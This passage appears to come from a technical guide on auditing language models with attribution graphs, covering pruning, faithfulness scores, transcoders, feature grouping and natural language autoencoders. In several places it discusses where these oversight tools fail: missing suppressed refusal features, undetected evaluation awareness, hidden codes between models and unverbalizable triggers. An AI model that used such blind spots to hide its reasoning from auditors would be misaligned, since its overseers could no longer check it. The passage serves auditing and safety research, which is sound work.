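| Get satisfying insight into 1,000 prompts, if a quarter of graphs provide it | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4 |
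| Have a 95% chance of including a failure that happens once in a million inputs | 3 million | 6 million | 3,000 |

These figures assume that unhelpful graphs take as long to read as helpful ones and that each prompt needs only one graph. Each graph explains a single output token, so fully explaining a 500-token answer would take 500 graphs and 1,000 hours of reading.

In practice, auditors would read only some of the graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs automatically, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and reviewed ten by hand. Two of the ten proved interesting. At two hours per graph, reviewing ten takes 20 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 would take 2,000. But this approach relies on the language model to choose which graphs people read, and a search for interesting graphs may miss a dangerous mechanism that seems uninteresting.

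### Why no number of nodes marks the limit

The evidence doesn't support a fixed limit, such as 50 nodes, on the size of graph people can check. In the path-finding study, the number of nodes people could handle roughly doubled when the graphs had fewer edges. Features of the whole layout, such as the number of crossing lines, generally mattered more than the length or straightness of the path people were looking for.

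Lindsey and colleagues often find the same feature active at several neighbouring tokens, with similar connections each time. A reader who has understood the feature once can pass over the copies fairly quickly, so 20 such nodes take much less work to check than 20 unrelated ones.

Clear labels let people handle several items as one. Narayanan and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and that an item can itself be complex. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until one sees them as CIA, FBI and NSA. This grouping helps only people who know the agencies, just as the label "say a capital" means more to an experienced circuit tracer than to a newcomer. Labels can also omit detail. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for that prompt but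 might for another.

A small explanation doesn't guarantee that people will find its errors either. They missed the error in the apartment formula even when the formula had only two features. Researchers could get a better guide than a node count by planting mistakes in attribution graphs, such as a wrong label or a missing backup route, and measuring how many of them experienced readers find in a given time.

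## Pruning an attribution graph

Nobody can check a graph with millions of edges, so software deletes most of it before anyone reads the rest. The usual method is the pruning algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025. It ranks nodes and edges by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

### How the algorithm ranks nodes and edges

A small made-up graph can show every step. It has two input tokens (T1 and T2), three features (F1, F2 and F3), one output, and three error nodes, one feeding each of F2, F3 and the output.

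The algorithm first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value. It then divides the weights of the edges into each node by their total, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Suppose this gives the following shares:

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 from F3, 0.3 from F2, 0.1 from error |
| F3 | 0.5 from F1, 0.3 from F2, 0.2 from error |
| F2 | 0.9 from T1, 0.1 from error |
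| F1 | 1.0 from T2 |

These shares form a matrix A, in which the entry A(t, s) is the share of t's input that comes directly from s. Nodes also affect the output indirectly. F2 supplies 0.3 of the output's input directly, but it also supplies 0.3 of F3's input, and F3 supplies 0.6 of the output's. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so the path through F3 adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and brings F2's total influence to 0.48. Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ gives those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is therefore

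B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Software can get the whole sum from one matrix inversion. In the small graph, the influences on the output are 0.60 for F3, 0.48 for F2, 0.432 for T1, 0.30 each for F1 and T2, and 0.268 for the three error nodes together. If a graph has several candidate outputs, the algorithm weights each by the probability the model gives it.

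The algorithm then keeps nodes from the top of the ranking until they account for about 80% of the summed influence. The sum here is 2.38 rather than 1 because each path counts once for every node on it. F3, F2 and T1 account for 64%. Adding either F1 or T2 brings this to 76%, but adding both brings it to 89%, so the algorithm keeps only one. Suppose it keeps T2 and deletes F1. This removes T2's only route to the output, whereas losing a single node at the boundary would hardly matter in a graph with thousands of nodes.

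Finally, the algorithm prunes edges. It rescales each node's remaining inputs to sum to 1 again, scores each edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the edges that make up about 98% of the total. All four remaining edges in the small graph survive. F2 is F3's only remaining input, so the share of the edge from F2 to F3 has risen from 0.3 to 1. A reader of the pruned graph would trace the whole output back to T1 and conclude that T2 did nothing, although T2 had 0.30 of the influence in the full graph.

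Taking absolute values also discards the direction of each effect. If one feature pushes a third feature up by 5 and another pushes it down by 4, their shares are 0.56 and 0.44, although the net push is only 1. Influence measures only the size of a node's effect, so a reader has to go back to the signed edges to find its direction. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but that would remove suppression from the ranking.

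### The replacement score and the graph completeness score

An auditor needs to know how much a pruned graph still explains. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, counting everything they deleted as error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the input tokens without passing through an error node:

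replacement score = Σ B(output, e), summed over all tokens e.

Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token or an error node, so the influences of the tokens and the error nodes sum to 1. In the small graph, the tokens' influences sum to 0.432 + 0.30 = 0.732, and the error nodes have the other 0.268. Deleting F1 turns T2's contribution into error, so the score falls from 0.732 to 0.432.

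The graph completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature, and for the output, let f(v) be the share of v's direct input that comes from tokens and features. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by influence on the output:

completeness score = Σ B(output, v) f(v) / Σ B(output, v),

where the output itself has a weight of 1. In the small graph, f is 0.9 for the output, 0.8 for F3, 0.9 for F2 and 1 for F1, which gives 2.112 / 2.38 = 0.887. Once F1 is gone, only 0.3 of F3's input is readable and the score falls to 1.512 / 2.08 = 0.727.

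The same deletion therefore lowers the replacement score by 0.30 and completeness by 0.16. A path with one unreadable step adds nothing to the replacement score, but its readable steps still add to completeness. Both scores count deleted nodes as error. If the software instead computed them from the rescaled graph, in which every remaining input is readable, both would be 1.

The two scores can also diverge on real models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact in a language model but kept the dictionary trained on the unedited version. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. More training on general text did not restore the replacement score. An auditor who reuses an old dictionary after a model update could see good scores on most prompts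 and miss the ones where the update matters.

High replacement scores are harder to get than high completeness scores. Zhuo and colleagues trained four dictionaries for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and scored their graphs on the same 100 prompts. The best dictionary's graphs had a completeness score of 0.902 but a replacement score of only 0.617, so 38% of the influence on the output came from error nodes even before any pruning.

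Replacement scores also depend on how many features are active, so they are informative only alongside the size of the graph. The dictionary that reproduced the MLP outputs least accurately in that comparison had the second-best replacement score, 0.589. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token against 360 for the best one. In the extreme case, reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 and leaves no error, but it is no easier to read than the model.

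### What each further cut costs

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four thresholds. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", and the model completed the made-up acronym with "SG".

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score | Completeness lost per 10 nodes removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
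| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 0.043 |

The first cut removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness very little. The last removes only 28 but lowers completeness almost as much as the cut before it, which removed 82. Per node removed, the last cut lowers completeness about eleven times as much as the first, as expected when the least influential nodes are removed first.

At the default setting, 30% of the input to the important nodes comes from sources the reader cannot see, and this rises to 42% at 27 nodes. The smallest graph may still be enough to support a contribution claim, for example that the model used the word "Security" to produce the S, if an intervention on the original model confirms it. A coverage claim is harder to support at any of these sizes, because even 236 nodes leave 13% unaccounted for.

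The 80% threshold does not follow from the mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making graphs small enough to read. Others mostly use the same or similar numbers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, while *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps 80% and 95%. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps 95% of node influence, which typically leaves 200 to 700 features before any grouping. An auditor who receives a pruned graph should therefore ask for its scores at several thresholds, because shortening a graph is much safer when the scores fall only a little between 95% and 80%.

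Some deletion happens even earlier. Many researchers run the algorithm in the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which can limit how many features it traces back from. The limit exists because the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and the matrix soon becomes too large. The default is 7,500 features. A prompt with 235 active features per token, the rate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would reach that limit at 32 tokens. Ameisen and colleagues use a similar shortcut for long prompts, repeatedly tracing back from the most influential nodes found so far and treating the unexplored ones as error.

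### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Both scores also depend on the kind of dictionary. The Dallas graph uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to their own layer and every later one. A feature in a per-layer transcoder helps to reproduce only its own layer's output.

Cross-layer transcoders give graphs with shorter paths because one feature can stand for something the model repeats over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. One path in the per-layer graph was seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer.

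For another prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the scores were:

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length probably explains much of this pattern. If 80% of the input is readable at every step, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about 0.8^2.3, or 0.60, of its influence free of error. At 78% and 3.7 steps, it keeps about 0.40. These estimates are close to both replacement scores, though the check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt. The cross-layer transcoder explains each step only slightly better and scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter.

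Ameisen and colleagues point out that in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show these steps, so it misdescribes the original model if the model works that way.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set a model's weights by hand so that they would know how it worked. The model takes four binary inputs, a, b, c and d, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and a single neuron in its second layer checks whether both are true. Lange and colleagues then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

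The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features had become a lookup table, with four of them detecting the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and writing that answer directly into the second layer's output. The original model needs its second step, because it can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. An attribution graph from this transcoder would have no error and so would get the maximum on both scores, even though it left out half the computation.

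Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the training penalty on active features. Activating a new feature in a later layer raises this penalty, but an already active feature can write to more layers while raising it only slightly. Skipping a step therefore often reproduces the model with the lowest penalty.

They acknowledge that the evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows the true mechanism. In Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the contribution to the top output to features in the first two layers, whereas per-layer graphs spread it fairly evenly across layers. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their best-scoring dictionary, which uses an average of 0.9 features per token in the last layer and 14 in one of the middle layers, since features from earlier layers account for part of what the last layers compute.

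One reader of the post by Lange and colleagues objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on non-binary values. That test would be useful, but some safety questions are about the intermediate steps. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model worked out, before answering, that it was being evaluated. If cross-layer transcoders tend to hide steps, failing to find such a step is weak evidence that the model skipped it, though finding one and confirming it by intervention is still good evidence that it exists, as with "Texas" in the Dallas graph.

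Switching to per-layer transcoders doesn't remove the risk. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues, using absolute value as a toy example, that a transcoder can use a different mechanism from the model even when it imitates a single layer. Per-layer graphs also have longer chains, and a reader who misses one link can't trace the path any further back. Where both kinds of graph exist for a model, an auditor can compare them and test any step that appears in only one. Many open models have only one kind. For Gemma 3, for instance, the transcoders listed with *circuit-tracer* are all per-layer.

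### Attention and inactive features

Because an attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows "Sally" features leading to "say Sally", but not how Claude 3.5 Haiku picked out "Sally", which was probably by attending to the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Neither score measures this omission, so a graph could have readable edges and both scores close to 1 and still leave out this step.

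Fixed attention also distorts the ranking used to decide what to delete. In a similar acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" had minimal measured influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention. If so, the word matters to the answer, but the algorithm would rank it low and might prune features that depend on it.

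Even before pruning, an attribution graph has no nodes for inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because recognizing his name suppresses its "can't answer" features, which are therefore missing from the graph. Refusal features would also be missing if a prompt got past a model's safeguards by suppressing them. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works well if the auditor already suspects what is missing. Otherwise, the auditor would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

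### How far the replacement model departs from the original

Pruning is accurate only if influence in the graph matches influence in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues measured this in three ways.

The strictest test runs the replacement model without any corrections. In this test, it agrees with the original model on the next token only 50% of the time. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, making them unlike anything in the dictionary's training data. Because graphs are built from the corrected version, this result reveals little about any particular graph, but it does show how much the replacement model depends on the corrections.

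A more relevant test compares the graph's predictions with ablations in the original model. For 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in turn and recorded how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influences in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings of feature pairs were identical and 0 would mean they were unrelated. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a low influence and a large effect. These pairs matter most for pruning because the algorithm would wrongly delete a feature that has a low influence in the graph but a strong effect in the model.

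This is encouraging, but a correlation of 0.72 still allows many individual mistakes. The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. The researchers held attention fixed in the original model too, so they could not detect effects that work through attention. With attention fixed, an intervention will almost certainly confirm the direct effects in a graph, so only the indirect effects are a real test.

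The third comparison gave the least reassuring results. The researchers disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement in the same way, and one layer later the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, the direction of the effect drifted gradually, and its size could become very inaccurate. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders did about equally well on direction.

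Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they give better replacement and completeness scores. Choosing a dictionary by these scores could therefore mean choosing one that predicts interventions less well. Claims about a single short step in a graph are safer than claims about a long chain, and an auditor who needs the whole chain should test its far end in the original model.

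### Other ways of choosing what to keep

Newer methods score features by what changes between two prompts. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, take a clean prompt and a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. The score of a feature f at a token position t is

S(f, t) = Σ (Δa × W(s)) · g(s), summed over all the places s that the feature writes to.

Here Δa is the difference in the feature's activity between the two prompts, W(s) is what the feature writes at s, and g(s) is how sensitive the answer is to a change there. A feature that is equally active on both prompts scores zero. This removes features that respond only to the general type of task, which clutter many attribution graphs. The shortened explanation therefore covers only the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what counts as relevant.

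Any method that scores features one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Suppose two features each recover 2% of the right answer's lead alone, but 10% together. The extra 6% beyond the sum of their separate effects is their synergy. Chen and colleagues test each feature close to the cut-off with eight of the features already selected, and raise its score if it works well in combination. They don't lower the scores of redundant features, which is sensible for safety work because a redundant feature may be a backup. But the method never tests pairs in which both features rank far below the cut-off, and such a pair could be important.

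Taking synergy into account helps most when explanations are very short. On the IOI task in Gemma-2-2B, Chen and colleagues measured how far the pruned model's predictions were from the original's, with 0 meaning no difference. With 50 features per prompt, taking synergy into account reduced the distance from 0.91 to 0.82. The simpler methods needed 75 features to reach about the same distance. With 200 features, taking synergy into account made no difference.

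Even the best selection of 50 features recovered only 34% of the original model's preference for the right name on average, and 200 features recovered 55%. Results varied widely between prompts. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with the influence ranking of Ameisen and colleagues, so nobody can yet say which deletes less of what matters at the same size. Chen and colleagues did, however, run the pruned model and measure its behaviour, which is an advantage over graph scores, since those are computed from the graph alone.

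Ranking features by ablating them one at a time worked poorly. It was competitive when 50 features were kept, but adding another 150 hardly helped. Chen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders are highly robust to changes in single features, which makes many features look unimportant when tested alone.

One can also prune the original model directly. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) attach an adjustable mask to every block, attention head, MLP and neuron. A mask of 1 lets a part work normally, and a mask of 0 replaces its activity with its activity on a corrupted prompt. Training adjusts all the masks at once, with a penalty for each part that stays on. They found that IOI needs every MLP block, whereas a task about comparing years can do without most of them, and that many neurons inside supposedly important components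 are irrelevant. This method avoids any mismatch between a replacement model and the original, but the auditor has to interpret neurons, which are much harder to label than features.

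## Grouping features and summarizing them in words

A pruned graph still has too many features for most readers, and many of them seem to mean nearly the same thing. Researchers therefore merge features into labelled supernodes and draw the simplified diagram that most people see. They have scores for what pruning removes, but much less evidence about what a group or a label leaves out.

### Grouping by hand

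Grouping is necessary because dictionaries tend to split one idea into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features also tended to be narrower in larger dictionaries. A general feature can be inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers, so that one feature might represent US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A smaller dictionary might split ideas less, but it would capture less of what the model computes.

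A supernode combines related features into one node. For example, when the model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. A reader loses nothing by treating them as one, because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

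This flexibility suits an author who has a particular claim to explain, but an auditor with a different question may need different groups.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping "likely loses information". Manual grouping also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalizes, because a different subset of the group may be active on the next prompt. The researchers did not measure how coherent their groups were. They also chose not to score their simplified diagrams, because these often omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that recognize a maths problem, and a low score might reflect only these omissions. Without a score, however, readers cannot tell whether anything else is missing.

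### Wrong groups and wrong labels

Grouping can lose information when it merges features that behave differently, or when a group's label is too broad or too narrow for what its features do.

The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" illustrates the first problem. One supernode combines features for the name "Michael", the full name, and other celebrities with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such mixed features in one supernode if they share something relevant to the prompt. But on a prompt about another celebrity, probably only some of these features would be active, so a reader who treated the group as a unit would make wrong predictions.

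Merging can also hide opposing effects. If one feature in a group adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, the group appears to do nothing, although removing either feature would change the output. An intervention may not expose a bad group either. Ameisen and colleagues usually change all the features in a supernode at once and use the range of layers with the strongest effect, so a group can pass this test even if one feature causes the whole effect.

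Labels also contain errors. Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts that activate it and looking at the outputs it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues say the resulting interpretations are typically "much too coarse" to explain exactly when features are active.

Addition is a rare case in which the researchers could check their labels completely, because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, as in 36 + 59. When they had seen only text examples, they thought it responded to sums ending in 5, because of what came next in those texts.

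The mistaken label is too broad. Ten ordered pairs of final digits have a sum ending in 5, such as 1 and 4 or 7 and 8, and the feature responds to only one or two of them.

The label also hides a step in the computation. Suppose a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, and the feature is active when this input f passes a threshold. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

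because both sides add up the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to pass the threshold on both pairs on the left. At least one pair on the right would then pass it too, although those numbers add up to 4 and 6. The replacement model therefore cannot get from separate digits to a general sum feature in one step. It first needs features for particular combinations, such as "6 + 9", and a later feature can then collect all the combinations that end in 5. With the wrong label, the diagram would show the last digit of the answer one step too early.

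Intervening on the original prompt might not reveal the mistake. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the "6 + 9" features on 36 + 59, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5. Inhibiting a feature for sums ending in 5 might well have disturbed the last digit too. A better test would use another problem, such as 27 + 48, where a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active but a feature for 6 + 9 should not.

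Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse in less orderly areas, and mention "dozens of gradations of refusal features". The label "refuses harmful requests" would be dangerously broad for a feature that responded only to requests about weapons, and no one can plot every possible harmful request to check the label.

### Three automated methods

In probe prompting, Birardi groups features by how they respond to variations on the original prompt. A language model suggests concepts, such as Texas or capitals, and writes probe prompts that keep the sentence structure but change the content. Software then records where each feature is most active on every probe, and fixed rules sort the features:

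- A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word.
- A feature in a later layer that mostly peaks on function words such as "is" is a "say X" feature, because the word it promotes often comes next.
- A feature whose activity spreads across a whole phrase represents a relationship.

The rules also name the groups, usually after the word that the features respond to or promote. Anyone can see why a feature was put in its group, which is an advantage over most clustering methods. But the names can be crude. The software uses only the first token of a longer name, so "United States" becomes "United". The method also depends on suitable probes. English probes produced no valid groups for a French prompt.

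*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of a model by what they respond to and what they affect. It uses the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, instead of dictionary features. For each prompt, each neuron gets an attribution profile, which is two lists of numbers. One list gives how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activity, and the other gives how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output.

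Two neurons belong together only if both lists match. Let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists and c that of their output lists, with negative values set to 0. Their similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean

s = 2ac / (a + c),

which the software averages over the prompts on which both neurons appear. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, s is only 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the outputs in opposite directions score 0. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups, though a researcher still has to choose how many. With 64 clusters on a set of questions about state capitals, almost no pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% of pairs under a standard clustering method.

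One language model, the explainer, writes a description of a cluster from examples that include the real numbers. A second model, the simulator, predicts those numbers from the description and the same examples with the numbers removed. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers.

Patel and colleagues leave nearly all the judgement to OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini. The model describes each feature based on five texts that activate the feature and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the other features to groups in batches, and merges, renames or drops groups. It isn't given the features' layers, their positions or the connections between them, so it may merge two "Texas" features that act at different steps.

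### What the scores test

Most of the published scores don't test the labels. They would stay the same if two groups' labels, such as "Texas" and "capital", were swapped on a finished graph.

| Method | Score | Result | Would swapping two labels change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Completeness and replacement scores | 0.83 and 0.54, down from 0.90 and 0.70 for the full graph | No |
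| Probe prompting | How consistently features in a group peak on the same token | 0.43, against 0.18 for clustering by cosine similarity | No |
| ADAG | Correlation between real numbers and those predicted from a description | 0.77 for inputs, 0.81 for outputs | No, because it tests a longer description |
| Language-model grouping | Choosing the group's feature from ten, given a description | 81% for the 50 most influential features | No, because it tests a new description |
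| Language-model grouping | Whether any label names the known intermediate step | 97 of 100 prompts | No |
| Probe prompting, 2026 version | Whether changing a group has the effect its label predicts | Yes, in all four subject areas | Yes |

The completeness and replacement scores depend only on which features Birardi kept. Birardi points out that three ways of grouping the same 39 features for the Michael Jordan prompt received nearly identical scores. An auditor can use these scores to judge how much is lost by selecting features, but not how good the groups are. The consistency score does compare groupings, but it covers only one prompt. The rules also sort features partly by where they peak, which gives them some built-in advantage on this score.

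ADAG's score does test descriptions against data. For eight groups people had made for the Dallas prompt, a human expert's descriptions scored 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, so the language models did about as well on inputs and better on outputs. The comparison favours the language models, because the researchers used the best of their 20 attempts, judged by the same score. Because the researchers tested the simulator on questions the explainer had seen, a description might score well on state capitals and fit nothing else.

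Readers of the graph usually see a label of a few words. Another language model writes this label from the longer descriptions, and the label itself is not scored. The labels are also unstable. In the appendix by Arora and colleagues, one cluster is labeled "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in another, and a second is labeled "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in the other. The longer descriptions have problems too, such as the one for the "Dallas Texas" cluster, which includes "hard drinks" among its examples of locations.

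The feature-choice test used by Patel and colleagues also doesn't use the labels on the graph, because a language model writes a new description of each group for the test. The nine wrong options are features that belong to no group, so a description as vague as "American places" might pass without distinguishing Texas from its neighbours. The test also compares descriptions only with other descriptions, so a mistake in describing a feature could carry over into the description of its group without lowering the score. A companion test avoids this by using the texts themselves. A language model reads a group's description and has to pick out, from ten texts, the five that activate the group's features. Groups made by people and groups made automatically both scored 82% on this test, where guessing would score 50%.

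The result of 97 in 100 is more useful to someone looking for a hidden reasoning step. Each prompt asked for the capital of the state or country containing a given place, and the test was whether a label named that state or country. In two of the three failures, the right features were in the graph, but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them. In the third, they were missing from the pruned graph.

Two things make this task easier than an audit. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the model's top answers, so it could have guessed "Texas" without the features, although it was told to take names only from the feature descriptions. Every prompt also needed an intermediate step, so the count measures how often the pipeline misses a step, not how often it reports one that isn't there. Patel and colleagues partly address both concerns by changing the groups' activity in the model. Switching off the group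 for the intermediate step lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised it.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the later version of Birardi's work, describes the largest test of this kind, with 45,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another. The labelled groups had the predicted effects in all four subject areas. This is good evidence that automatic labels can be right, at least for factual recall in one small model.

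Even an intervention can show that a group of features affects the output without confirming the group's label. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Without intervention, 28% of its answers were harmful. Switching off a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share to 88%, and doubling the activity of a cluster that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Both results fit the labels but don't confirm them.

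Switching off another cluster, labeled "urgent medication reminders", eliminated the harmful answers. After looking more closely at where the cluster was active, Arora and colleagues conclude that it seems to be responsible for following instructions in general. From the label and the intervention alone, an auditor might have concluded that it was the specific cause of the bad advice.

Addition remains difficult for the automated methods. Patel and colleagues found that their labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. ADAG sorted Llama's neurons into 256 clusters with labels such as "sums near 42", many of which matched clear patterns across the 10,000 problems. But for 18 + 24, switching off or doubling any single cluster didn't change the model's top answer, perhaps because several routes lead to it.

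An automated method can also discard the features an auditor is looking for. Patel and colleagues instruct GPT-5 mini not to form groups for the format of a prompt, such as "fill-in-the-blank", and to drop groups with no clear connection to the question or the answer. These instructions make the graphs easier to read, but features for the format of an exam question might be the best clue that a model has recognized a test. A safety auditor would therefore want different instructions, or at least a list of all the features left ungrouped.

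### Describing an activation in prose

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to explain activations without using features or groups. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's state at one token and one layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates an activation directly into a few paragraphs of text.

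A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimizes the average squared error,

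L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

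where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions therefore carry most of the information that distinguishes one activation from another, but 20% to 40% of the variance is missing, and nothing guarantees that the missing part is unimportant for safety.

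The loss doesn't reward text for being readable or true. To get readable descriptions, the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

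The two models might also develop a private code hidden in normal-looking prose. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes should have ruined the reconstructions if the information were in the exact wording, but they lowered the FVE only slightly. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

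The descriptions can reveal plans that a model has not yet expressed. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers edited a description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

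### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The descriptions often include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that did not appear in the text. Descriptions of the couplet quoted an earlier line that did not exist.

A made-up example shows how training can reward such a sentence. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for Korean history and one for a particular king, and its true value is (4, 0). If the description leaves out the subject, the reconstructor guesses (0, 0) and the squared error is 16. If the description falsely mentions the king, the reconstructor might guess (3, 1), for an error of 1 + 1 = 2. The false sentence removes seven-eighths of the error because it also conveys the right subject. Training on reconstruction also does little to remove a sentence that the reconstructor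 ignores, because that sentence has no effect on the error.

The evidence from real descriptions fits this account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model extract and check the descriptions' claims about the input text. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and most false claims were at least somewhat related to the text. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. These patterns were too noisy in individual transcripts to make the reconstructor a reliable fact-checker. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

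The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because such claims are more often true. Repetition is only a rough guide, since the verbalizer may repeat a mistake.

These checks cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects have no such reference, so their error rate could be higher or lower. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. It may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

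The descriptions are also long. At about 500 tokens each, describing every token of a 1,000-token transcript would produce half a million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run the method on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to describe or, as with auditing agents, have another model read the descriptions.

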